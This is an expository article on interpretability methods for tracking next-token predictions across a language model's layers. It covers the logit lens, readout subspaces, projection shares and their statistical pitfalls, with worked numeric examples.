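# Low-dimensional readout subspaces for tracking next-token decisions across the layers of a language model

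## What does it mean for a model to favour a token before its last layer?

A readout subspace is a low-dimensional slice of a language model's internal state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to track how the few most likely next words compare at each layer. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its final internal state, a long list of numbers, with another list that belongs to that word and stays fixed after training. Researchers can make the same comparison with the state of an earlier layer. It is much less clear what the result means there, and people who write that a model "decides" on a word at some layer can mean quite different things.

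### From prompt to prediction

The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" is a running example in *PatchLens* (2026) by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, who built a browser tool for looking inside models. The model's answer is "Rome". To produce this answer, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" alone into four. The model then turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, called the hidden state or residual stream at that position. In the largest GPT-2 model, *d* is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

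A stack of layers now revises the hidden states. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. Each layer makes its revision by addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention part of the layer contributes $a_\ell$, which carries information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network contributes $m_\ell$, which depends only on the current position. The prediction for the word after "of" forms at the position of "of", so attention has to carry whatever the model has computed about the Colosseum to that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), applies the equation repeatedly to show that the state after the last layer *L* is the original token vector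 plus the sum of everything the layers have added. A layer can therefore remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding a vector that cancels it.

Two steps remain. The final normalisation rescales the last hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, the gain. (One common variant also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.) The output matrix, or unembedding, then produces the scores. It has one row per token, and this row is the token's unembedding direction. Because the gain is a fixed multiplication, one can fold it into the rows once and forget about it. With $w_t$ for the row of token *t* after folding, the token's logit, its raw score, is

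$$z_t = w_t \cdot u, \qquad u = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_L}{\lVert h_L \rVert}$$

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) infers from this formula that the hidden state's direction, not its length, determines which token scores highest. An update of a given size therefore matters less when the state it is added to is already long.

Finally the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

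$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Add the same constant to every logit and it cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the probabilities stay as they were. For two tokens *a* and *b* the sum in the denominator cancels as well, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot u$$

The difference on the right is the margin between the two tokens. If "Rome" has logit 7 and "Paris" has logit 5, the margin is 2 and "Rome" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable. Logits of 107 and 105 would give the same odds, so we can't infer how probable a token is from its logit alone.

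### The logit lens

The hidden state has the same *d* coordinates after layer 20 as after the last layer, so we can apply the final normalisation and the output matrix to it. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and the ranking often came close to the final one well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" and the final one was "oregressive". But in a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the correct "plasma" appeared only in the very last layers, although the word was already in the prompt.

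In the post, nostalgebraist questions why the lens should work. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its hidden state at every layer, and the lens would then show gibberish even though all the information survived. The post gives two reasons why real models might not do this. The additive design makes it easy to leave information where it is, and a common training penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make the explanation plausible but don't prove it, and nostalgebraist acknowledged that parts of the pattern remained puzzling.

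In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain that the model's real output depends on $h_\ell$ plus all later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. The logit lens also assumes that a direction that represents "Rome" at the last layer already represents "Rome" at layer 20. It fails badly on some models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often just the input token. Their tuned lens first passes the hidden state through an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, fitted separately for each layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first multiplies the hidden state by the average derivative of the final hidden state with respect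 to the hidden state at that layer.

### Subspaces, shadows and angles

To compare two tokens' logits, we can picture a hidden state as an arrow from a corner of a room's floor. In an invented example, "Rome" has the unembedding direction (2, 1, 0) and "Paris" has (1, 2, 0), where the third number is height. If the hidden state is (3, 1, 4) and we ignore normalisation, the logit of "Rome" is 2·3 + 1·1 + 0·4 = 7 and that of "Paris" is 5, so "Rome" leads by a margin of 2.

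A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by scaling and adding a given set of vectors. The two token directions are both horizontal, so their subspace is the horizontal plane. The hidden state's height is its largest coordinate, but it does not affect either logit.

To measure inside a subspace, we want an orthonormal basis, which is a set of arrows of length one, at right angles to each other, whose combinations reach the whole subspace. For the floor, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) form such a basis. The token directions themselves are unsuitable because they point partly the same way, so measuring along each of them would count the shared part twice. The QR decomposition, a standard routine, converts any set of arrows into an orthonormal basis for the same subspace.

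The projection of the hidden state onto the floor is (3, 1, 0). Its squared length is 10, against 26 for the full hidden state, so the projection share is 10/26, or about 38 percent. The remaining 62 percent comes from the height and has no effect on the scores of these two tokens at this layer. In a real network it could still affect them later, since a later layer could read the height and change the hidden state's projection onto the floor in response.

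The singular value decomposition (SVD) takes a set of vectors and returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the vectors collectively extend along them. Each direction has a singular value that measures this strength. For "Rome" and "Paris", the SVD gives the diagonal (1, 1, 0) with singular value 3 and the cross-diagonal (1, −1, 0) with singular value 1, both after scaling to length one. Moving the hidden state along the diagonal raises both logits by the same amount and leaves the margin unchanged, while moving it along the cross-diagonal changes the margin. A researcher who kept only the strongest direction, as people often do to simplify data, would therefore discard the one that determines which token is ahead. This is one reason to work with differences between token directions, $w_a - w_b$, which cancel the part the two tokens share.

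Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. Two pages of an open book, for example, lie in planes that meet along the spine, so one principal angle is zero and the other is the angle between the pages. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compute these angles in the usual way. They write an orthonormal basis for each subspace as the columns of a matrix, multiply the transpose of one matrix by the other, and take the singular values of the product, which are the cosines of the angles. They use the mean cosine as a similarity score between 0 and 1. For pages 30 degrees apart, the cosines are 1 and 0.87, so the score is 0.93. The book example is slightly misleading because two planes through one point in three dimensions must share a line, whereas two random planes in a space of several thousand dimensions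 are close to perpendicular in every direction.

### Three claims in one sentence

A claim that a model "decides on Rome at layer 20" may mean that applying the output matrix to the layer-20 state ranks "Rome" first. This ranking reflects how well the state lines up with the stored direction for "Rome", but does not show when the information arrived. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about a related projection method that can read a model's next sub-goal from around layer 40. Most of the attention heads that handle the goal are in layers 40 to 50, so the method may suit those layers and perform badly elsewhere, and the sub-goal may have been present earlier.

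The report may instead mean that the answer is decodable at layer 20. To check this, a researcher trains a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts some property from hidden states, and tests it on prompts it has not seen. The probe can use any direction in the hidden-state space. For a fixed set of candidate answers, any readable answer is therefore also decodable, because the stored token directions are themselves a linear classifier. But a decodable answer may not be readable, and the gap is sometimes large. Lombardo and colleagues compared a trained lens, which also has fitted weights, with the logit lens on two models of 32 billion parameters. From the first layer on, the trained lens ranked the model's eventual token first at roughly 20 percent of positions, while the logit lens almost never did so until the final phase. Some of the trained lens's early matches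 presumably occur because a fitted map can learn which words tend to follow others without using the deeper computation.

The claim that a model favours a token at layer 20 may instead be causal, meaning that changing the state at that layer changes the output. The standard test is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces all or part of a hidden state with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The output switched from "Rome" to "Paris". But the logit lens, applied to the same state, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so a test that required "Paris" to rank first would have classed the state as undecided.

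The patch shows that the information separating the two runs passes through that position at layer 20, in a form the later layers can use. This isn't enough to conclude that "Paris" was settled at that layer. The transplanted state contains whatever the network had computed about the Eiffel Tower by then, and changing the landmark's name in the prompt would have changed the answer too.

The layer where a probe reads a property best can be far from the layers where changing the hidden state affects the last layer, at least for properties other than the next token. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues, with speakers who ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A linear probe for the partner's level of expertise worked best at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of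 0.79 where guessing would give 0.25, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then added the difference between two dialogues' hidden states at a given layer and measured how much of it reached a probe at the last layer, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

Part of that rise is expected, because a patch at the readout layer itself scores about 1 by construction. A late-layer probe also seems unreliable for measuring an attribute that has become so hard to decode. The near-zero effect at layer 8 is harder to explain away, though it comes from one model and a small synthetic corpus.

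*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on bracket sequences have decodable directions in their hidden states that they do not need for their behaviour. Further interventions suggest that an attention layer does read these directions. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that a direction is unused, because other pathways may carry the same information.

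How much a component moves a lens readout is also a poor estimate of how much it affects the model's answer. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used the Jacobian lens on open-weight models and found three components that moved the readout by amounts within 12 percent of one another, although their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. A large movement in the readout is therefore a reason to run an intervention to measure the component's effect.

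### Why follow only a few candidates?

Mazaheri's main model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Almost all of them are hopeless continuations of any given sentence, and their logits can move around a good deal without consequence. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, makes this precise. For a small change that shifts each logit by $\delta_t$, the change in the predicted distribution (measured by KL divergence) is approximately

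$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<s} p_t\,p_s\,(\delta_t-\delta_s)^2$$

Each pair of tokens is weighted in proportion to the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Suppose that after "She poured the milk into the", "cup" and "glass" each have probability one half. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the split to about 55 to 45. The same change to two tokens with one-in-a-million probabilities would barely affect the distribution. An ordinary distance between logit vectors is the same in both cases.

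Xu tested whether this matters on ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. He subtracted the component that all logits share, sorted the directions of the final hidden state by singular value, and altered the state within the weakest 5 percent. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the prediction several times as much, because the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Still, a summary that weights every token equally is liable to discard the directions that separate closely ranked candidates.

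Comparing only a handful of candidates also reduces the number of coordinates needed. Five tokens have at most four independent differences, so four coordinates are enough to record every margin among them, while the full state has thousands.

When an experimenter chooses two candidate tokens in advance, one can score well above the other even though the model is unlikely to output either. For example, "Rome" could overtake "Paris" at layer 20 in a model that is about to write "the". *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a similar problem in Pythia-6.9B. On sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject across a relative clause, the model scored the correct verb above the incorrect one 75 percent of the time, but the correct verb was never the top token in the full vocabulary. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026)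 instead takes the candidates from the model's own rankings, selecting the top token and its closest competitors anew for each window of layers.

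## How is a readout subspace built from the top-ranked tokens of several layers?

A researcher builds a readout subspace by taking the tokens that rank highest over several consecutive layers and turning their unembedding directions into a small set of axes. They then project every layer's hidden state onto those axes to track how the tokens compete. Jeong and colleagues published a full version of this procedure, and several other works use parts of it. The linear algebra is short, but a few seemingly minor choices change what the resulting numbers mean.

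### The procedure

1. Pick the position whose next token is of interest, and a layer window, for example layers 16 to 23 of a model with 32.
2. Apply the logit lens at each layer in the window and list the *k* tokens that rank highest.
3. Merge the lists into one set of *m* tokens. Keep a count of how often each token appeared, in case frequent tokens should weigh more.
4. Look up the unembedding direction of each token, with the gain of the final normalisation folded in.
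5. Remove what the directions share, either by subtracting their average from each one or by taking differences between pairs.
6. Run a QR decomposition or, if the rank is to be cut, an SVD to get an orthonormal basis.
7. Set the rank, which is the number of basis directions to keep.
8. Project the hidden state of every layer onto the basis, including layers outside the window, and record the margins and the projection share.

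The counts from step 3 make no difference unless step 7 discards something, because stretching a vector doesn't change the space it spans.

Skipping the folding in step 4 and using the bare rows of the output matrix gives a slightly different subspace, and the margins no longer match those of the lens. In some models, the normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned constant. Xu absorbs all of this into the output matrix without changing any logit. The learned constant becomes a fixed offset for each token, which has to be added back when computing a margin.

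Step 5 can use either of two averages. Subtracting the average of the selected tokens leaves exactly the directions that separate them from one another. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary generally leaves one more direction, which measures how the selected tokens as a group differ from the rest of the vocabulary. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) subtracted the vocabulary average for a different purpose, to find the tokens most associated with each attention head in GPT2-small. They then scaled each direction to length one. They report that the scaling lowers the scores of tokens that are hard to interpret, and that subtracting the average first preserves statistical properties linked to how likely the model is to generate a token.

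The order of these operations also matters when comparing a few candidate tokens. Scaling two token directions before subtracting them gives a vector that no longer measures the margin between the tokens, unless the directions had equal length. Scaling after subtraction avoids this problem because it doesn't change the direction of the difference.

### Four cities and three layers

In this example, an invented model has four coordinates and a vocabulary of four cities, and we ignore normalisation. The unembedding directions are Paris (1, 1, 0, 0), London (1, −1, 0, 0), Rome (1, 0, 1, 0) and Berlin (0, 0, 0, 1). The window covers three layers, and *k* is 2.

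| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (3, −0.3, 0.4, 2) | (3, 0.6, 0.5, 2) | (3, 1.5, 0.5, 2) |
| Paris logit | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| London logit | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Rome logit | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Berlin logit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top two | Rome, London | Paris, Rome | Paris, Rome |
| Paris–Rome margin | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Projection share | 1.9% | 4.5% | 16.1% |

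The merged list holds Rome, London and Paris, but not Berlin, which is never in the top two. The differences are Paris − London = (0, 2, 0, 0), Paris − Rome = (0, 1, −1, 0) and Rome − London = (0, 1, 1, 0). All three have zeros in the first and fourth places, so axes 2 and 3 span the readout subspace. At layer 1 the hidden state has −0.3 and 0.4 on those axes. Their squares add up to 0.25 out of a total of 13.25, which is the 1.9 percent share.

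Paris overtakes Rome at layer 2, where the projection share is only 4.5 percent. The share more than triples at layer 3, so using that jump to locate the change of leader would place it one layer too late.

Without step 5, the share would be 70, 71 and 74 percent. The three token directions span axes 1, 2 and 3, and all three cities have the same large value on axis 1. These shares would suggest that most of the state is used to choose between the cities from the start, but most of each share comes from axis 1, which doesn't affect which city is ahead.

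### What survives the projection

The projected state is much smaller than the original, so it is fair to ask whether it still gives the right logits. It does for the selected tokens, as long as nothing has been cut in step 7. Write the basis vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$, so that the projection of a hidden state $h$ is $UU^\top h$. A token direction $w_t$ that already lies in the subspace is its own projection, which means $UU^\top w_t = w_t$. Therefore

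$$w_t\cdot(UU^\top h) = (UU^\top w_t)\cdot h = w_t\cdot h$$

In a real model the logit is $\sqrt{d}\,(w_t\cdot h)/\lVert h\rVert$. The identity covers only the numerator, so the length in the denominator must come from the full state. Normalising the projected state by its own length instead multiplies every logit by one over the square root of the projection share. With a share of 4 percent the factor is 5, so a true margin of 2 becomes 10, and odds of 7 to 1 become 22,000 to 1. The mistake is easy to miss because the selected tokens stay in the correct order.

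The identity above assumes that the token directions lie in the subspace. After step 5 only their differences do, so the projection preserves the margins between these tokens but not their individual logits. In the example, the layer-3 state projects to (0, 1.5, 0.5, 0). The logit of Paris falls from 4.5 to 1.5, London from 1.5 to −1.5 and Rome from 3.5 to 0.5. All three fall by 3, so a softmax over them gives the same probabilities as before. The projection does not preserve the margin between Paris and Berlin, which shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5 because Berlin's logit falls by only 2.

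The part of the state outside the subspace can still affect the selected tokens' probabilities through the length of the state. Making that part ten times stronger would preserve the tokens' ranking, but it would also make the state about ten times longer, so normalisation would divide the margins between the tokens by about ten. A margin of 2, which gives odds of about 7 to 1, would shrink to 0.2, which gives little better than even odds. *How much of the residual stream is "output token" focused?*, an informal and undated blog post about two small models, suggests that the relative predictions among the selected tokens would stay the same, but this is true only of their ranking.

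*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* proves a related result for changes in the last hidden state caused by adding context to a prompt. The part of the change outside the subspace of the answer tokens does not affect those tokens' logits, up to an error that grows with the square of the change's relative size. The changes in the paper's experiments were large for this approximation, typically 35 to 64 percent of the state's length. Margins predicted from the theory still correlated with observed margins at 0.9 or above for three of the four models, and at 0.79 or above for the fourth.

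How many dimensions does such a subspace have? Choose any one of the *m* tokens as a reference, *r*. Every difference is a combination of differences from the reference:

$$w_a - w_b = (w_a - w_r) - (w_b - w_r)$$

The *m* − 1 differences from the reference span at most *m* − 1 dimensions. The three cities gave two dimensions. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies how a model represents numbers, subtracted the common mean from the directions of the ten digit tokens in a model with 5,120 coordinates. The centred directions spanned 9 dimensions.

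The count can be lower when a researcher takes differences only within each layer. For example, if the top tokens at layer 10 are all city names and those at layer 14 are all country names, the differences connect cities with cities and countries with countries, but no chain of them connects "Rome" with "Italy". The projection then preserves every margin within each group but can distort the margins between the groups, which may be the interesting ones. Centring the merged list avoids this problem.

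### Jeong and colleagues' version

Jeong and colleagues wanted to detect hallucinated answers from the way a model's hidden states move through its layers. Because the directions that carry readable information change with depth, they fit a new basis for each window of eight layers instead of using one fixed set of axes for the whole network. A new window starts every four layers, and the last one always ends at the final layer. A model with 32 layers has seven windows.

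At every token position and every layer in a window, the method applies the output matrix to the state and ranks the vocabulary. It takes the top token and the 32 tokens ranked just below it, then subtracts each lower-ranked token's unembedding direction from the top token's. A mask excludes padding and special tokens, such as those marking speaker turns, and can also restrict the procedure to the answer. The method scales each difference to length one so that tokens with unusually long directions don't dominate. If a window yields more differences than a set cap, it draws a random sample with a fixed seed. It then takes an SVD of the stacked differences, keeps the 16 strongest directions as the basis, and corrects rounding errors with a QR step.

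The formulas in this recipe depart from the general procedure by applying the output matrix directly to a state normalised at that layer, without the final normalisation's own gain. The rankings can therefore differ from those of the standard logit lens. In the four-city example, a final gain of 2 on the third coordinate would change Rome's direction to (1, 0, 2, 0), and Rome would lead Paris at layer 2 by 4.0 to 3.6.

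The more important departure is that each basis covers all the eligible positions in a text. For an answer of 100 tokens, one window produces 100 × 8 × 32 = 25,600 differences before any sampling, and the basis has only 16 directions to represent them. Even a single position at a single layer can produce 32 independent differences, twice as many as the basis can hold. The basis therefore no longer preserves margins exactly. It is closer to a summary of the kinds of choices that arise throughout the answer than to a frame for a single prediction.

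Because the windows overlap, most layers belong to two of them, and the paper is inconsistent about which one supplies the basis. Its definition assigns a layer to the window that started later, but its closed formula and worked example assign it to the window that started earlier. Layer 4 would use candidates from layers 4 to 11 under the definition, but from layers 0 to 7 under the formula and example. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between them, since the definition builds the basis partly from tokens that are not yet top-ranked.

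Changing the basis between windows can also make a state's coordinates jump when the state hasn't moved. A subspace has many orthonormal bases, and an SVD may return any of them when directions are about equally strong. Suppose the SVD returns axis 2 followed by axis 3 for the first window, and the same axes in reverse order for the next. The coordinates of a stationary state would then change from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5). Jeong and colleagues remove such jumps by rotating one window's coordinates to match the next window's as closely as possible. They multiply the transpose of the new basis by the old one, take the SVD $P\Sigma Q^\top$ of the product, and use $PQ^\top$ as the rotation. When the two subspaces overlap too weakly for a rotation to make sense, they skip it and start afresh with the new window.

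They also record how much the subspace changes between consecutive windows, using the sine of the largest principal angle. A single new direction can raise this measure to its maximum. If two 16-dimensional subspaces share 15 directions and the last ones are perpendicular, the sine is 1, the same as if the subspaces had nothing in common. The mean cosine, which Lombardo and colleagues use, would be 0.94. The projection kernel, for which Yamagiwa and colleagues sum the squared cosines, would be 15, roughly the number of dimensions the two subspaces share. The last two measures seem more informative for token contests, because single candidates routinely enter or leave the list.

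A small recurrent network then learned to predict hallucinations from the length of each step, the angle by which the path turned, the change in the subspace and several related quantities. Jeong and colleagues tested it on five model families with HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and used ChatGPT to label the answers. They report the AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a non-hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The values ranged from 62 to 76 percent on question answering and from 52 to 58 percent on dialogue.

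This is modest evidence that the motion inside the subspace carries information about errors. On question answering, only about one answer in seven was a hallucination, so always predicting "sound" would have been right about 85 percent of the time, while the network's best accuracy was 73 percent. The training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which raises detection but lowers accuracy. The scores also reflect the whole pipeline, so measuring how much the choice of tokens contributed would require running the same pipeline with random 16-dimensional subspaces.

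### One prompt or many?

A basis built for one prompt and one position contains the top candidate tokens there. It has few dimensions and preserves the margins between those candidates exactly. But its coordinates have no meaning for another prompt, where the top candidates might be "is" and "was". The basis is also chosen using the same hidden states that the researcher then measures with it, so selection alone can produce patterns.

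Pooling the top tokens of many prompts gives one set of coordinates for all of them, but it can make the subspace large. If 200 prompts contribute five different tokens each, the merged list has 1,000 tokens and the subspace has up to 999 dimensions. That is about a quarter of the space in a model with 4,096 coordinates, so a state pointing in a random direction would have a projection share of about 24 percent. The researcher then has to reduce the rank heavily, and token contests that appear in only a few prompts are the most likely to be represented poorly.

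Tasks with a fixed set of answers avoid this difficulty. The ten digits in *Beyond the Readout* give the same nine-dimensional subspace in every prompt. The multiple-choice questions in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* have only the letters A to D as answers, but the basis still varies a little with the prompt because the paper removes the part of each letter's direction that points along the model's original hidden state before the QR decomposition. It removes this part because the state's length never affects the answer. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the resulting subspace of at most four dimensions would contain about 0.1 percent of the squared length of a random change.

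*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) builds its subspace from gradients pooled across prompts instead of from unembedding directions. The paper studies activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, on questions with the answers A, B and C. For each training prompt, it computes how each of the three margins (A–B, A–C and B–C) would respond to a small change in the hidden state at one chosen layer. An SVD of all these gradients gives the basis. The paper chooses the rank on separate validation prompts, using the average fraction of the squared gradient that the basis captures, and freezes everything before using the test prompts.

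The three gradients from one prompt span at most two dimensions, since the A–C margin is the sum of the other two. Gradients from different prompts can span more, because the later layers respond differently in different contexts, and a direction that favours A over B in one prompt may not do so in another. At an early layer, gradients have an advantage over fixed unembedding directions because they reflect what the remaining layers do with a change. However, each gradient describes only small changes around one state, and the coordinates no longer correspond to logit lens scores.

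Separating training, validation and test prompts seems worthwhile for token-based subspaces too. A researcher could choose the tokens and rank on one set of prompts and report shares and margins on another, but only if the prompts have the same candidates.

### The effects of k, window and rank

A larger *k* adds tokens to the list, which raises the projection share whether or not the extra tokens matter. For a state that points in a random direction, the expected share is the rank of the subspace divided by the number of coordinates. For the nine-dimensional digit subspace in *Beyond the Readout*, this is 9/5,120, or 0.18 percent. Any reported share should be accompanied by the expected share for a random direction.

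*How much of the residual stream is "output token" focused?* runs a few prompts through Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, takes the 30 tokens that each model ranks highest in its final prediction, and applies a QR decomposition to their unembedding directions. It uses no candidates from a window of earlier layers, and the procedure as described has no centring step. It then projects the hidden state at every layer onto the 30-dimensional subspace and divides the length of the part inside the subspace by the length of the part outside. By the final layer, this ratio is roughly 24 percent, compared with about 11 percent for a subspace of 30 random directions.

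A ratio of 24 percent means that the projection accounts for 5.4 percent of the hidden state's squared length. The post describes it as nearly a quarter of the state, but the lengths of perpendicular components don't add up to the length of the whole. The random figure of 11 percent corresponds to a share of 1.2 percent, which is about what theory predicts. Thirty directions should capture 1.5 percent in Qwen, which has 2,048 coordinates, and 1.0 percent in Llama, which has 3,072. The top 30 tokens therefore account for a small part of the state, though clearly more than chance.

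Varying *k* from 10 to 200 produced a smooth curve with no obvious cutoff. At 200 tokens the ratio was still only about 37 percent, which is a share of 12 percent. A random subspace of 200 dimensions should capture 9.8 percent of the squared length in Qwen and 6.5 percent in Llama. The measured share was four to six times the random expectation at *k* = 30, but less than twice at *k* = 200. The larger number of dimensions could therefore explain most of what the extra 170 tokens add.

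The ratio was already around 20 percent in the early layers, which the post interprets as a sign that the model has some idea of its output from layer 1. The four-city example suggests a more mundane possible explanation. Without centring, the subspace includes whatever the 30 directions have in common, and a hidden state could lie partly along that shared direction for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Repeating the measurement with 30 unrelated tokens in place of the 30 random vectors would help distinguish between these explanations. The post acknowledges substantial statistical uncertainty, and its numbers are best treated as rough, preliminary estimates.

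The layer window determines which tokens can enter the list. A late window tends to include the final top token and its closest competitors in the last layers, but it misses tokens that led early and then faded. If the window in the four-city example covered only layers 2 and 3, London would never appear, and the subspace would shrink to the single direction that separates Paris from Rome. The projection share would then be 1.8, 0.04 and 3.2 percent at layers 1, 2 and 3. It nearly vanishes at layer 2 because the two cities are almost tied there. With only two candidates, the share measures the gap between them regardless of which one leads, so a dip may be the point where the lead changes. In an early window, the top tokens may be the nonsense that the logit lens often gives in early layers, and the axes will then separate words that the model was never going to produce.

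*PEARL* (2026), a method for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, uses a late window in a much simpler way. At the first point where an agent's runs diverge, it tracks the logit of the token the model chose through the latter half of the layers. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, this gives 18 numbers in place of a final hidden state with 2,560. The method scales these 18 numbers to a vector of length one and uses them to group similar decisions. They take little compute, but they don't show whether the chosen token is gaining on its rivals, whose logits may be rising too.

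A higher rank makes a subspace more complete but reduces the contrast between layers. Lombardo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a different kind of subspace, obtained at each layer from an SVD of the matrix that a trained lens adds to the hidden state. They varied the rank from 1 to 50 percent of the number of coordinates. Higher ranks kept more of the lens's effect, as measured by the squared singular values, but made the subspaces of different layers look more alike. At full rank they would be identical, since each would be the whole space. They settled on ranks between 5 and 15 percent and found lower ranks noisy. These percentages don't carry over to subspaces built from a few tokens, because 16 directions out of 4,096 are only 0.4 percent, but larger token-based subspaces will also overlap more by chance.

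A token-based subspace can often avoid the trade-off. For a single position and a short list of *m* candidates, it can keep all *m* − 1 directions, so every margin stays exact. In Jeong and colleagues' recipe, however, if the chosen rank exceeds the number of dimensions the differences span, the procedure fills the rest of the basis with arbitrary perpendicular directions. Five candidates and a rank of 16 would give four meaningful axes and twelve unrelated to the tokens.

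When directions must be cut, how often a pair repeats across layers affects which directions are kept. In the four-city example, the top-minus-competitor rule gives Rome − London at layer 1 and Paris − Rome at both layers 2 and 3. The SVD gives the repeated difference a singular value of 1.41 and the other a value of 1. A rank-1 basis therefore preserves the margin between Paris and Rome exactly, but reduces the margin between Rome and London to zero at every layer. Rome and London were the top two cities at layer 1, only 0.1 apart. If each pair had counted only once, the two singular values would have been equal and the choice of direction arbitrary.

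The error from a cut can also be larger than one would expect from the singular values. The error in the margin between two tokens equals the dot product of the discarded part of their difference and the discarded part of the hidden state. After normalisation (with the gain folded into the token directions), a state with 4,096 coordinates has a length of 64, and most of that usually lies outside the subspace. If the cut removes a piece of length 0.05 from the token difference, the margin could shift by up to 3.2, enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked tokens. A shift of around 0.05 would be typical if the discarded piece pointed in a random direction relative to the state. That isn't guaranteed, but comparing the margins before and after the cut takes only a few dot products per layer.

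## Which patterns does the method produce by itself?

A readout subspace is built from the tokens that certain layers rank highest, so the hidden states of those layers point partly towards it regardless of what the model is computing. If the window covers the last few layers, the projection share and the logits of the chosen tokens will tend to rise towards the end of the network. A network that added random vectors at every layer would produce the same rise, so the rise alone does not show that a decision is forming.

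### A rising curve from noise

In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, each layer adds a random vector of the same typical length. The vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, whose unembedding vectors are also random and equally long. No layer computes a decision, but some token must still rank first at the end. The layer-16 state already contains half of the 32 updates that sum to the final state, so it also leans towards that token.

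We can calculate how strongly. Scale the normalised logits so that an unselected token has mean 0 and variance 1 at every layer. If a token has the value *s* at layer *m*, where the researcher picks it, its expected squared logit at layer $\ell$ is

$$\rho^2 s^2 + (1-\rho^2), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{\min(\ell, m)}{\max(\ell, m)}$$

The largest of 128,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so $s^2$ is close to 20. The table shows the share of the state's squared length that the selected directions hold, divided by the share that the same number of random directions would hold. The last column uses a single subspace built from the top token at each of four layers.

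| Layer | Picked at layer 8 | Picked at layer 32 | Picked at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 20 | 6 | 11 |
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 24 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| 32 | 6 | 20 | 13 |

If a researcher dates the onset of the prediction to the first layer where the multiple reaches ten, the onset is layer 4 with the early pick, layer 16 with the late pick and layer 8 with the merged one. The early pick also produces a peak followed by a decline, which a researcher could mistake for an initial prediction that later layers replace.

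This is only a baseline, because each layer's update in a real model depends on the updates before it. The baseline also changes shape if later updates are longer than earlier ones. If the state doubles in length between layers 24 and 32, the layer-24 state accounts for only a quarter of the final squared length, and the late pick's multiple at layer 24 falls from 15 to about 6. Most of the rise then happens in the last eight layers, so noise can also produce a steep late rise.

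### Random subspaces are too weak a control

The usual comparison is with a random subspace, whose average share is its rank divided by the number of coordinates. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of directions common to many tasks, proves that this average holds for any state.

A random subspace is an unfair baseline because it isn't chosen for its fit with the state. In 2,048 dimensions, one random direction holds about 0.05 percent of the state's squared length, while the best of 128,000 random directions holds about 1 percent, twenty times as much. By a similar calculation, the best 30 directions hold about 17 percent in 2,048 dimensions and 12 percent in 3,072, in both cases roughly twelve times the share of a random subspace.

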